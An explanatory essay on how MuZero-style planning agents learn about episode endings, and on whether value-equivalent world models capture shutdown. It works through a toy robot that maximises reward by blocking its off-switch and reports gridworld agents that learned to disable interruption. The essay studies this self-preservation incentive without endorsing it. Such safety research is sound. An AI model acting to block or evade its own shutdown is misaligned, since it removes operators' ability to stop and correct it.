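# Value-Equivalent World Models and Shutdown: What MuZero-Style Agents Learn About How Episodes End

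## What does it mean for an agent to model its own shutdown?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some of these programs also plan, using a learned model of their surroundings to work out where each possible action would lead before they act. The best known is MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its model learns to predict only immediate reward, later reward and MuZero's own choices of action. If a person switches off such a program, it earns no more reward. A model that predicts reward might therefore contain information about the off-switch, and planning with that model might lead the program to avoid being switched off. Whether this happens depends partly on what one means by a model of shutdown.

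### States, rewards and value

In reinforcement learning, the program is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is called the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a description of its current situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number, and the next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess.

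Training pushes the agent towards policies with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the discounted return the agent can expect from there.

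Murphy notes that discounting by γ can also be read as assuming that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent that discounts at 0.9 and cannot be stopped has the same values as an agent that does not discount but has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step. One therefore cannot tell from the values alone whether an agent gives less weight to later rewards or accounts for the risk that the interaction will end.

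A *world model* is the learned part of an agent that predicts what would follow from its possible actions. *Planning* means using those predictions to choose actions. In the simplest version, the agent tries out sequences of actions inside the model. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards, plus a learned estimate of the value of what comes after the last step. Then it takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state and plans again.

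World models are traditionally trained to predict the next state or the next camera image. Murphy notes that a model with limited capacity may then get better at predicting background pixels, which fill most of the image, and neglect a small moving object that matters for control. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Christopher Grimm and colleagues argued that limited capacity is better spent on models that are directly useful for planning with values, and they counted MuZero among the successes of this approach. Such a model may leave out anything that makes no difference to value, so the existence of an off-switch does not guarantee that the model represents it.

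### Termination and truncation

Episodes stop for two reasons. *Termination* is a real end, such as the end of a chess game or a robot's fall down a staircase. Formally, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and which yields no further reward. *Truncation* is a cut in the recorded data, usually at a time limit, after which the agent could have continued.

The difference shows up in the equation from which agents learn values:

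v(s) = E[r + γ(1 − d) v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward for the step. E is the average over possible outcomes when the agent follows its policy. The number d is 1 if the episode terminates on this step and 0 otherwise. On a terminating step, the factor (1 − d) is 0, which removes the value of future rewards and leaves only r. If the episode is truncated instead, d is 0 and the learner uses its own estimate of the reward it would have received in the rest of the episode.

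*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for training environments, illustrates the effect with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, an agent loses nothing by crossing it so fast that it would crash a moment later. The agent learns to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued, if the finish line only truncates the episode.

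Pardo and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found two kinds of behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot. When they treated the time limit as a real end and let the agent see how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward in its last moments to gain distance. When they treated the limit as a truncation, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 200 steps.

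A shutdown, meaning an ending that someone imposes from outside the task, is not clearly a termination or a truncation. The robot stops earning reward, which suggests termination. But the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of Gymnasium, defines truncation as an ending that comes from a condition outside the formal description of the task, and a person reaching for a switch can fit that definition too. Pardo and colleagues likewise recommend that a learning agent keep counting estimated future reward after any ending that the environment did not cause. Whoever sets up the training has to choose how to classify a shutdown, and may do so without noticing. Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, reported both kinds of ending through a single "done" signal, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many implementations treated the two as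 identical.

### A robot that can block its switch

A small example shows why the decision matters. A robot earns 1 for each step of work. After each working step, an operator switches it off with probability 0.1, and the robot then earns nothing more. The robot can also spend a step blocking the switch, which earns 0 but removes the risk from that step on. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the robot always works and never touches the switch. Its value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, where one factor of 0.9 is the discount and the other is the chance that the robot is still running. This gives v = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. If the robot instead blocks the switch first, it earns nothing for one step and then works without risk, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Blocking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Working for one step before blocking is worth less, at 1 + 0.81 × 9, or about 8.29.

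A robot that maximises reward should therefore block the switch at once. It has this incentive because shutdown cuts off future reward, even though its reward function includes no term for the switch and no penalty for shutdown. The incentive also holds for a range of other numbers. Blocking is better than working whenever the chance of a switch-off exceeds about 1.2 per cent per step, if the discount factor stays the same, or for any discount factor above about 0.76, if the chance of a switch-off stays the same. A robot that discounts future reward heavily, with a factor of 0.5, would do better to keep working, since work is then worth about 1.82 and blocking only 1.

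All of this assumes that the training data record a switch-off as a termination. If the engineers record it as a truncation, d stays at 0 and the learner fills in the value of continuing, provided the last recorded state looks like any other working state. Work then appears to be worth 10 while blocking is still worth 9, so the robot has no reason to touch the switch, even though the operator switches it off as often as before.

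*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test environment with much the same structure. The agent loses 1 point per step and must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. One tile in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, and a button outside the corridor disables the freeze. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same environment, reports 42 points in 8 steps for an uninterrupted agent that ignores the button, and 38 points in 12 steps for one that takes the detour to press it. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step up to the limit of 100 steps, so the direct route averages about −29 and pressing the button scores far higher on average.

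Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms there. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, as theory had predicted, because it can learn about the best action from data that another policy produced. This result required a small code change so that Rainbow learned from the move the interruption forced on it, not the one it had selected. An incentive in the rewards therefore does not determine what a particular algorithm will learn. Neither algorithm plans with a learned world model, so the result does not carry over directly to MuZero.

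### The shutdown problem

Researchers call the general difficulty the "shutdown problem". *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes it as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down. It also drops the ban on causing a request, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

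The last requirement, competence, makes the problem hard. An agent that cares only about the next step would never give anything up to block a switch, but it would be of little use. Thornley proves, under some assumptions about the agent's preferences, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to influence whether someone presses the button later. The robot's threshold of 0.76 is a simple case of this. Proposals for agents that are neutral about when shutdown comes try to avoid this result by dropping one of its assumptions.

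Policy documents now ask for much the same property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it *interruptibility*, meaning operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

### Three senses of "modelling shutdown"

An agent can model its own shutdown in three senses, and it can do so in one of them without the others.

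In the weakest sense, an agent models its own shutdown if it has learned that some states and actions have lower value because of shutdown. A robot that assigns 5.26 to working and 9 to blocking has learned this, but neither number refers to a switch or an operator. Working would also be worth 5.26 if a slippery floor ended the episode on one working step in ten, or if the job were safe but gave a reward of only 0.526 per step.

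Lower value is nevertheless enough to change behaviour. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe a robot that happens to block access to its stop button while trying random actions. That trial lasts longer and brings more reward, so the robot may come to prefer the actions that led to it. They point out that the robot need not be aware of the button.

The differences in value have to come from experience, though. In one of their grid worlds, Riedl and Harrison trained an agent that could disable the button, but nobody pressed the button during training. The agent went straight to its task and earned 9,967 points per trial. When a simulated human began pressing the button after training, the agent's total fell to 5,655, and it still did not disable the button.

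In a stronger sense, an agent models its own shutdown if it can predict that the episode will end. Its model has an output, or some internal quantity, that gives a 10 per cent chance that the episode will stop after a working step. Murphy's survey shows a world model with such an output alongside its predictions of reward and the next state. With a *continuation predictor* of this kind, the agent can distinguish the slippery floor from the badly paid job, which it cannot do from the value 5.26. The predictor still need not contain any information about causes.

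Pardo and colleagues describe how a time limit appears random to an agent that cannot see the clock. If the agent stands in its starting position for every episode of T steps, episodes seem to end there with probability 1/T per step, but if it always walks away at once, they seem never to end there. The time limit is the same in both cases, but the frequency the agent would learn depends on the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced its training data. A predictor may therefore be accurate for the agent's past behaviour but wrong for an action that a planner is considering for the first time.

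In the strongest sense, the agent represents the *shutdown mechanics*: who or what triggers a shutdown, under which conditions, and which actions change its probability. The test is whether this representation still works in new situations, such as when the robot moves to another building where the operator stops it from a phone. A robot that has learned only that a certain movement near a certain switch leads to higher value couldn't apply that knowledge there. A robot that represents the mechanics could work out, without ever having tried it, that losing the phone's signal would have the same effect as blocking the old switch. Hiding the switch from the robot's sensors might not prevent it from learning these mechanics because, as Riedl and Harrison warn, an agent may infer that a button exists from other observations.

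People can disagree about MuZero because they have different senses of modeling shutdown in mind. Thornley uses MuZero as an example of an agent that poses no shutdown problem, since it "doesn't know that we humans could shut it down" and could not prevent it. This is hard to dispute for a program that plays chess, because its training environment contains no operator and no switch. But Thornley also allows "knows" to mean "acts like it knows", which is a much easier standard to meet. A robot that has learned only the two values would block its switch every time in the building where it was trained, and anyone watching would say that it acted as if it knew about shutdown.

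Whether a MuZero-style agent models its own shutdown therefore depends on which sense is meant. If the robot's training data record switch-offs as terminations and include some attempts to block them, the agent learns to predict a lower value for work that is not protected from switch-off. MuZero has no separate output for endings, so a prediction of one would have to be implicit in its internal state. Its training targets require it to capture the mechanics of shutdown only as far as they affect the rewards, values and choices in its data. These answers are inferences from how such agents learn, because no published experiment appears to have tested a MuZero-style agent on shutdown directly.

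## How does MuZero learn and plan, and what happens at the end of an episode?

MuZero builds on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero plans with a simulator that contains the rules of the game. For any position, the simulator lists the legal moves, returns the position that follows each one and reports whether the game is over. In MuZero, a neural network trained on the program's own games does all three. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in the board games and beat earlier programs' average scores across 57 Atari video games.

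The network learns about endings from the numbers it has to predict and from how the training code treats the last steps of each game, since it isn't given a rule for when a game ends.

### The three parts of the model

The model consists of three functions:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The *representation function* h turns the observations up to time t into a *hidden state* s₀, an array of numbers that represents the current situation. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, a probability for each action, and a value v. MuZero can apply g repeatedly to simulate any sequence of actions without acting in the real environment. The subscript k counts these imagined steps.

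MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble the real situation. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that MuZero is not trained to predict future observations or hidden states. The same study added a term that trained the network to predict observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change MuZero's behaviour.

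The input to h limits the information the model can use. In Atari, h receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and in Go it receives the last 8 board positions. For chess, DeepMind extended the history to 100 positions so that the network could correctly predict draws that depend on much earlier moves. A shutdown can also depend on earlier events. If an operator switches a robot off after an hour of continuous work, a network that receives only the last 32 frames cannot detect when the hour is up, unless a clock is in view.

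### What the network learns to predict

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains on short stretches of them. For a stored moment t, the network computes s₀ and then applies g to the next K actions that MuZero really took. DeepMind used K = 5. Training reduces the difference between the predictions at each step and what the record shows:

loss = Σ (k = 0 to K) [ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)] + Σ (k = 1 to K) ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

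Each ℓ measures the error in one kind of prediction. The observed reward is u, the value target is z, and π is the policy that MuZero's search recommended at that moment. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large. The correction for an error at step 5 passes back through all five applications of g, so the dynamics function learns to keep information that helps predict rewards, values and policies a few steps later.

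The value target in Atari combines observed rewards with an estimate:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Here n is 10, and ν is the value that MuZero's search computed n steps later. In board games, z is the final result, which is 1, 0 or −1. These games give no reward before the end, so DeepMind left out the reward term for them.

The Atari discount γ is 0.997 per action, so a reward about 230 actions away counts half as much as an immediate one. Each action lasts four frames, which makes 230 actions roughly 15 seconds of play.

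### The tree search

To choose an action, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures using *Monte Carlo tree search*. The root of the tree is s₀, and every other node is a hidden state that g has produced. A *simulation* is one trip from the root to a new node. DeepMind used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, which has fewer possible actions.

Each simulation starts with *selection*. At every node it passes, the search takes the action a with the highest score:

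Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) × c

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action. P is the probability that the learned policy gives the action. N counts how often the search has tried an action, and the sum runs over all actions b at that node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. At first the learned policy has the most influence over which actions the search tries, but as visits to an action accumulate, its average result matters more.

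When the search reaches an action it has not tried at that node, it *expands* the tree. It calls g once to get a reward and a new hidden state, and f once to get a policy and a value.

The *backup* then carries this information towards the root. If the new node lies m steps deep, the search computes for each node k on the path

Gₖ = rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + … + γ^(m−k−1) rₘ + γ^(m−k) vₘ

which is the predicted reward along the rest of the path plus the discounted value at its end. These results update the running averages Q, and the visit counts rise by one. The search also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values it has found in the tree. A path that leads to shutdown therefore looks bad only in comparison with other paths in the same tree.

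After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at the root with a probability that depends on the visit counts. The same counts become the policy target π, so the policy learns to imitate the search. By the end of training, MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the learned policy alone. If a robot's searches kept giving the most visits to blocking its switch, the robot would likewise learn to block it with little or no search.

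### Endings without a game-over signal

When a path in the search tree reaches checkmate, AlphaZero's simulator signals that the game is over, and the search stops there and uses the true result. MuZero has no output for "game over", so it treats the checkmate like any other node and uses the network's predicted value. A later simulation may select another move after the checkmate, and g then returns another hidden state and f another value. These values enter the averages MuZero uses to choose a move.

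The search gives the right answer only if the network predicts the same value for every node beyond the end, so DeepMind treated finished games as absorbing states during training. In Atari the repeated value should be 0, because the agent has already collected all its rewards. In a board game where the network predicts no rewards, the repeated value would have to be the result of the game, because otherwise the search could not distinguish a win from a loss.

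*Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, posted by the GitHub user ipsec, sketches a later version of MuZero that can also learn from stored data. If a position is within n steps of the end, its value target adds up the remaining rewards and includes no estimate of anything after them. A position past the end has a value target of 0 and no policy target. A fragment of the 2019 code, posted by davidADSP, also sets the reward past the end to 0. These rules have the same effect as setting d to 1 in the value equation from the previous section.

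The network therefore learns to predict 0 further reward after an episode ends. This makes an early ending unattractive in a task where the agent earns a point per step, but attractive in one where it loses a point per step.

The targets do not require the network to distinguish a finished episode from a situation in which no more reward is available. A robot locked in an empty room has a value of 0 and expected rewards of 0, just like a robot that is off. The search still produces a policy target for the robot in the room, whereas a finished episode has none, but no target requires the network to give the two situations different hidden states. MuZero also trains on only five imagined steps at a time, so if the search goes deeper, nothing guarantees that the predicted value will stay at 0 after an ending. How closely trained networks keep it at 0 has to be measured.

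### Endings that happen by chance

The original dynamics function, g, is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always give the same next hidden state. This suits chess better than the robot from the previous section, which an operator switches off after one working step in ten. After an imagined working step, the robot could be either on or off, but g can return only one hidden state.

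Training resolves this by averaging. Suppose a robot always works and has a value of 5.26. After the first step, it is still running in nine out of ten records, with a value of 5.26, and off in the tenth, with a value of 0. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74. The search then computes 1 + 0.9 × 4.74, which gives 5.26 again. If the training records continue past the switch-off, the predicted rewards for successive working steps also fall, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The model thus gets the value of working right, although its hidden state represents a blend of the two outcomes and no branch of the tree contains a robot that is off.

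MuZero's Atari version keeps a little more information than this. It predicts value as a set of weights on 601 possible numbers. In this example, training would push about a tenth of the weight onto 0, which is close to predicting a switch-off. However, the search reduces these weights to a single number. It takes the average on a compressed scale, similar to a square root, which lowers the predicted value when outcomes are mixed. By the paper's formula, the robot's predicted value after one step would be about 4.53 instead of 4.74, so the risk of a switch-off would look slightly worse than it is.

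Averaging can give wrong predictions when the agent reacts to chance events. Suppose a warning light comes on before the operator reaches for the switch, and the robot blocks the switch whenever it sees the light. The robot then works two steps in a row only when the light stays off. A deterministic model learns to predict the results of "work, then work" from those safe occasions alone, so it underestimates the danger of working regardless of the light. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this problem, but also reports that MuZero coped surprisingly well with random environments. One reason was that the learned policy steers the search away from misleading branches that begin with an action the policy rarely takes.

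*Stochastic MuZero*, a later version from DeepMind, represents chance directly. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) explains that it uses five functions, compared with MuZero's three. One new function takes a hidden state and an action and produces an *afterstate*, which represents the situation after the agent acts but before chance takes effect. Another new function predicts how likely each *chance outcome* is from that afterstate. The dynamics function then combines the afterstate with one outcome to produce the next hidden state. In the search tree, nodes where the agent chooses an action alternate with nodes where the search draws an outcome at random. The program averaged about 510,000 points in the puzzle game 2048, roughly as many as other learning programs.

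For the robot, one chance outcome could mean "still running", with probability 0.9, and another "switched off", with probability 0.1. The model would then represent the risk of shutdown as a separate probability. But whether the model learns such an outcome depends on how engineers record the end of an episode. In *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), an encoder assigns the next observation one of 32 codes, and the model learns to predict the code. The loop that records an episode stops before it stores the final observation, so a switch-off leaves the encoder nothing to encode. A reader asked below the code what should replace the chance outcome after the end of an episode, and the thread contains no answer. The model can learn a code for "off" if the engineers add a final observation. If they leave it out and skip the step, the codes describe only the cases in which the robot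 kept running.

### How implementations differ

The deterministic versions of MuZero also differ in what they do after the last recorded step. In ipsec's pseudocode, training feeds g only the actions the agent took. If an episode ended two steps after the chosen moment, the imagined sequence stops there. The network learns that the first state after the end is worth 0, but it gets no training on steps beyond that state.

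*LightZero* (2023) introduced an open toolkit for building and comparing MuZero-style agents. OpenDILab's *Source code for lzero.mcts.buffer.game_buffer_muzero* prepares the toolkit's training data. For steps past the end of an episode, it fills in random actions and sets the rewards and values to 0. The network therefore learns to treat the end as an absorbing state, in which no action makes any difference.

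For the robot that always works, this difference affects deeper searches. With LightZero's method, records of switched-off robots stay in the average at every imagined step, and the search arrives at 5.26 at any depth. With the pseudocode's method, a record drops out one step after the switch-off, so only robots still running contribute to the next step. The predicted reward then stays at 1 and the predicted value at 4.74 at every imagined step. A search five steps deep would value unprotected work at about 6.89, and so underestimate how much the switch lowers the robot's return. This calculation takes the posted pseudocode literally. DeepMind's full program may well fill in the missing steps, since the MuZero paper mentions absorbing states.

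MuZero's pseudocode stops an Atari game at a time limit of 27,000 actions, or half an hour of play, even if the game is not over. It then stores the game exactly as it stores a finished one, so a truncation counts as a termination. This hardly matters in Atari, because the pseudocode uses n = 5 and only the last five positions of such a game lose their estimate of later reward. It matters more for the robot, whose episodes last ten steps on average, with about 41 per cent of its positions falling within the last five steps of an episode. If engineers used this code unchanged for the robot, they would record every switch-off as a termination, and the robot would have a reason to block its switch.

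OpenDILab's code includes an estimate of later reward only if the position n steps ahead lies within the stored segment of the game, and the function that checks this has no information about why the segment ended. By contrast, Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.algorithms.mcts_models* (2020) has a setting, off by default, that excludes from training any steps after an episode that a time limit cut short. Engineers who used this setting and classed switch-offs as time limits would remove the zeros from which the network could learn that a switch-off means losing reward. The same code can add an output that predicts whether the game is over, which serves as a continuation predictor.

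Engineers can also create endings that a game does not have. In many Atari games, the player has several lives and continues after losing one. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from much less data, and lists a setting that treats each lost life as the end of the episode. This gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid losing a life than the score alone would.

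EfficientZero also discounts more steeply, by 0.997⁴ per action, or about 0.988. For an agent that earns 1 point per action, an ending removes about 84 points of discounted future reward with this discount and about 333 with MuZero's. EfficientZero would therefore have a much weaker incentive to prevent the same shutdown.

EfficientZero also changes what the hidden state contains, by adding a loss term that trains each predicted hidden state to match the one that h computes from the real next observation. Without this term, the average score across 26 Atari games fell from 1.94 times the human level to 0.88. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into images. Without the term, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen but not the screens that followed imagined actions. With it, the decoder recovered their basic content. Unlike the original MuZero's training,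 EfficientZero's therefore encourages the hidden state to represent a visible shutdown, such as the screen going dark, even where the shutdown makes no difference to reward.

Ye and colleagues reported in 2021 that the existing open-source versions of MuZero, including the popular muzero-general, could handle only simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They would have been hard to use for shutdown experiments in more complex environments.

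### Where the design came from and who uses it now

The idea of training a model only on what matters for value predates MuZero. DeepMind's 2017 Predictron learned an abstract model whose total predicted reward matched the value in the real environment, but it did not choose actions. Value Prediction Networks, from the same year, added actions and a simple search, and the MuZero paper calls them perhaps its closest precursor. Value Prediction Networks did not predict a policy, so their search relied on values alone. MuZero combined this kind of model with AlphaZero's search and learned policy. The Predictron and its successors are *value-equivalent* models because planning with them is meant to give the same values as planning in the real environment.

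Researchers continue to build on the design. *OptionZero* (2025) lets MuZero plan with learned sequences of several actions, and *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to expand many parts of the search tree in parallel. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, a close relative that also separates the agent's actions from chance. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero as a main example of a world model for planning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes a family of related systems that extends beyond games. One of them, Sampled MuZero, searches over a sample of the possible actions, so it can plan when there are too many to list, as with the continuous movements of a robot arm.

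## Which facts about shutdown must a value-equivalent model keep?

A model can predict values correctly and still be wrong about much of the world. How wrong it can be depends on which policies' values it has to get right. It must keep a fact about the off-switch only if that fact changes the value of at least one of those policies. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave the first formal definition of value equivalence. A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduced a weaker definition and connected it to MuZero. The applications to the robot below are inferences from these definitions, not results from the papers.

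### Two definitions

In both papers, a model consists of a predicted reward for each state and action, and a predicted probability for each possible next state. Together with a policy π, the model defines a *Bellman operator*, which looks one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

The input v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The operator adds the reward for the next step to the discounted number v assigns to the next state, and E averages over the policy's actions and their possible outcomes. If v is the policy's true value function, the operator returns it unchanged.

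A model is *value-equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if its own operator T̃ gives the same results as the real one:

T̃_π v = T_π v  for every π in Π and every v in V

Each value function v constrains what the model must predict. The robot earns 1 per working step and faces a 10 per cent risk of being switched off after each one. If v is 0 everywhere, the operator returns the expected reward, so the model has to predict a reward of 1. If v is 1 when the robot is off and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9, the real environment gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 for a working step, while a model with the right reward but no shutdown gives 1. To match the environment for both functions, the model must include the 10 per cent risk.

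*Proper value equivalence* drops the functions and compares only the values of the policies:

ṽ_π = v_π  for every π in Π

Grimm and colleagues derived this definition by applying the operator k times instead of once. As k grows, the result approaches the policy's value from any starting function, so in the limit the choice of functions no longer matters, and the test that revealed the 10 per cent risk can no longer detect it.

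### How many models remain

Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. With all policies and all functions, the first definition leaves only the true model, or no model if the agent's network cannot represent the true one. Much smaller sets have the same effect, as long as some policy in the set takes each action in each state and the functions can be combined to produce any other function.

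*The Value Equivalence Principle* also gives a rate. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities that remain possible span at most

|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The robot has three states (running with an open switch, running with a blocked switch, and off) and two actions, so the bound reaches 0 with two policies and three functions. It never reaches 0 with a single policy, because one policy cannot reveal the separate effects of working and blocking.

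Under proper value equivalence, many models can remain even if the set contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that all of them are good enough for perfect planning, meaning that the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. This holds because a planner only needs to compare values, and the model gets all the values right. The model only needs to be right about *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

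In one experiment, Grimm and colleagues examined a value-equivalent model of a small grid world. The model contained many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow, but its errors cancelled out in the values. Economists call the underlying problem *identification*, the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from other models that fit equally well (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

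For the robot, one such rival model treats working with an open switch as having no risk of shutdown and a reward of 0.526 per step, and gets everything else right. In this model, always working is worth 0.526/(1 − 0.9) = 5.26, the correct value. Grimm and colleagues use the same construction in their proofs, where each state of a false model leads only to itself and gives a reward of (1 − γ) times the state's true value.

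This model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, including the one that blocks the switch first and then works, which is worth 9. A perfect planner using the model would therefore block the switch, although nothing in the model switches the robot off. The model overestimates the value of a policy that tosses a coin between working and blocking until the switch is blocked, giving 8.66 instead of 8.40. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that some models give correct values for every deterministic policy but not for every random one.

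### A risk that looks like falling pay

MuZero's loss penalises wrong rewards as well as wrong values. It therefore rules out a model that predicts a reward of 0.526 for the first working step, because the recorded reward is 1.

Value equivalence does not rule out a model without a shutdown. Suppose the hidden state contains a number x, which starts at 1. Each step of work with the switch unblocked gives a reward of x and then multiplies x by 0.9. Once the robot blocks the switch, x stops changing. The predicted rewards for steady work are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which match the falling averages that MuZero learns from records that continue past a switch-off. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26.

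| | Real environment | Safe job at 0.526 | Falling pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the first three working steps | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0.526, 0.526, 0.526 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| Value of always working | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Value of blocking at once, then working | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of working once, then blocking | 8.29 | 8.63 | 8.29 |
| Value of tossing a coin until the switch is blocked | 8.40 | 8.66 | 8.40 |

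The model with falling rewards gives every policy its correct value in this example. Its predictions would also fit a robot that nobody ever switches off, but whose battery loses a tenth of its strength with each unprotected step. In the model, x takes the place of the probability that the robot is still running, and a certain reward of 0.9 has the same average as a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. The values match exactly only because the robot has no choices left to make after a switch-off. They could differ if the robot had a warning light to react to.

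Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that a deterministic model can be enough more generally. Under certain continuity conditions, there is always a single next hidden state whose value equals the average value of the possible next states. This is because the average lies between the lowest and highest of these values, and a value that varies continuously across a connected space takes every number in between. For the working robot, the average is 4.74. None of the robot's three real states has this value, but MuZero's hidden state can represent a blend of running and off. The theorem covers one step at a time and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right model.

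Voelcker and colleagues also found that losses like MuZero's can penalise a model for representing chance. Suppose a model has the true 10 per cent risk and draws "running" or "off" at random during training. Its draws will often differ from the record, even though its probabilities are right. With a squared loss on the value after one step, its average penalty is about 4.99. A deterministic model that always predicts 4.74 has an average penalty of only about 2.49, which is the variance in the data from random switch-offs. The model with the true risk incurs this variance twice, once from the data and once from its own draws.

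A loss of this type therefore favours a model that predicts falling rewards over one that predicts shutdown with the right probability. Voelcker and colleagues' correction draws at least two samples from the model and subtracts an estimate of the model's own variance. This clearly improved agents that used a MuZero-style loss with a stochastic model on simulated humanoid control tasks, but it made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

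*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, described MuZero's value learning as biased in random environments. The 2025 analysis attributes the bias to random models instead, so a deterministic model avoids it even in a random environment. Stochastic MuZero is a special case because its model receives a code for the actual outcome during training, so its predictions do not depend on an unrelated random draw. However, Voelcker and colleagues note that Stochastic MuZero's training method introduces its own bias.

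The model in MuZero's Atari version has to capture slightly more information than an average, because its value prediction is spread over bins for many possible numbers. *The Value Equivalence Principle* counts each bin, and each part of the policy, among the functions that MuZero's model has to match. The bins can distinguish a switch from a weakening battery, because only a switch puts any weight on a value of 0 after one working step.

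### Which policies are in the set?

A model must assign the correct value to blocking the switch only if some policy in the set blocks it. Otherwise, proper value equivalence allows the model to assign blocking any value. For example, the model could assign it a value of 0 or 100 and still give the correct value for a robot that always works.

Grimm and colleagues used this kind of gap to argue that leaving out any deterministic policy is unsafe without knowing more about the environment. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner will choose a worse one. This applies to the robot, whose only optimal policy is to block its switch and then work. If the model undervalues blocking, the robot keeps working and never blocks the switch, whereas if the model overvalues it, the robot tries blocking and collects data that correct the error.

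For MuZero, the policy that matters is the behaviour policy, which produced the training data. Grimm and colleagues derived an inequality of the form

C × (average MuZero loss) ≥ (value error for the behaviour policy)²

where C is a positive constant. The value error is the gap between the policy's true value and the value one gets by looking K steps ahead in the model. A small MuZero loss therefore means that the model is close to proper value equivalence for that one policy. The derivation simplifies MuZero's loss and assumes that errors in the value estimates are not concentrated in a few states. In a random environment, it also gives only a loose guarantee, because random outcomes keep the loss above zero even for the best model.

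Getting one policy's value right is a weak requirement on a model if that policy mixes actions, because the model's errors can cancel. For example, a robot that blocks its open switch on one step in a hundred and works on the others has a value of about 5.45. A model that treats blocking as worthless and puts the risk of a switch-off at 8.1 per cent, instead of the true 10, gives the same value.

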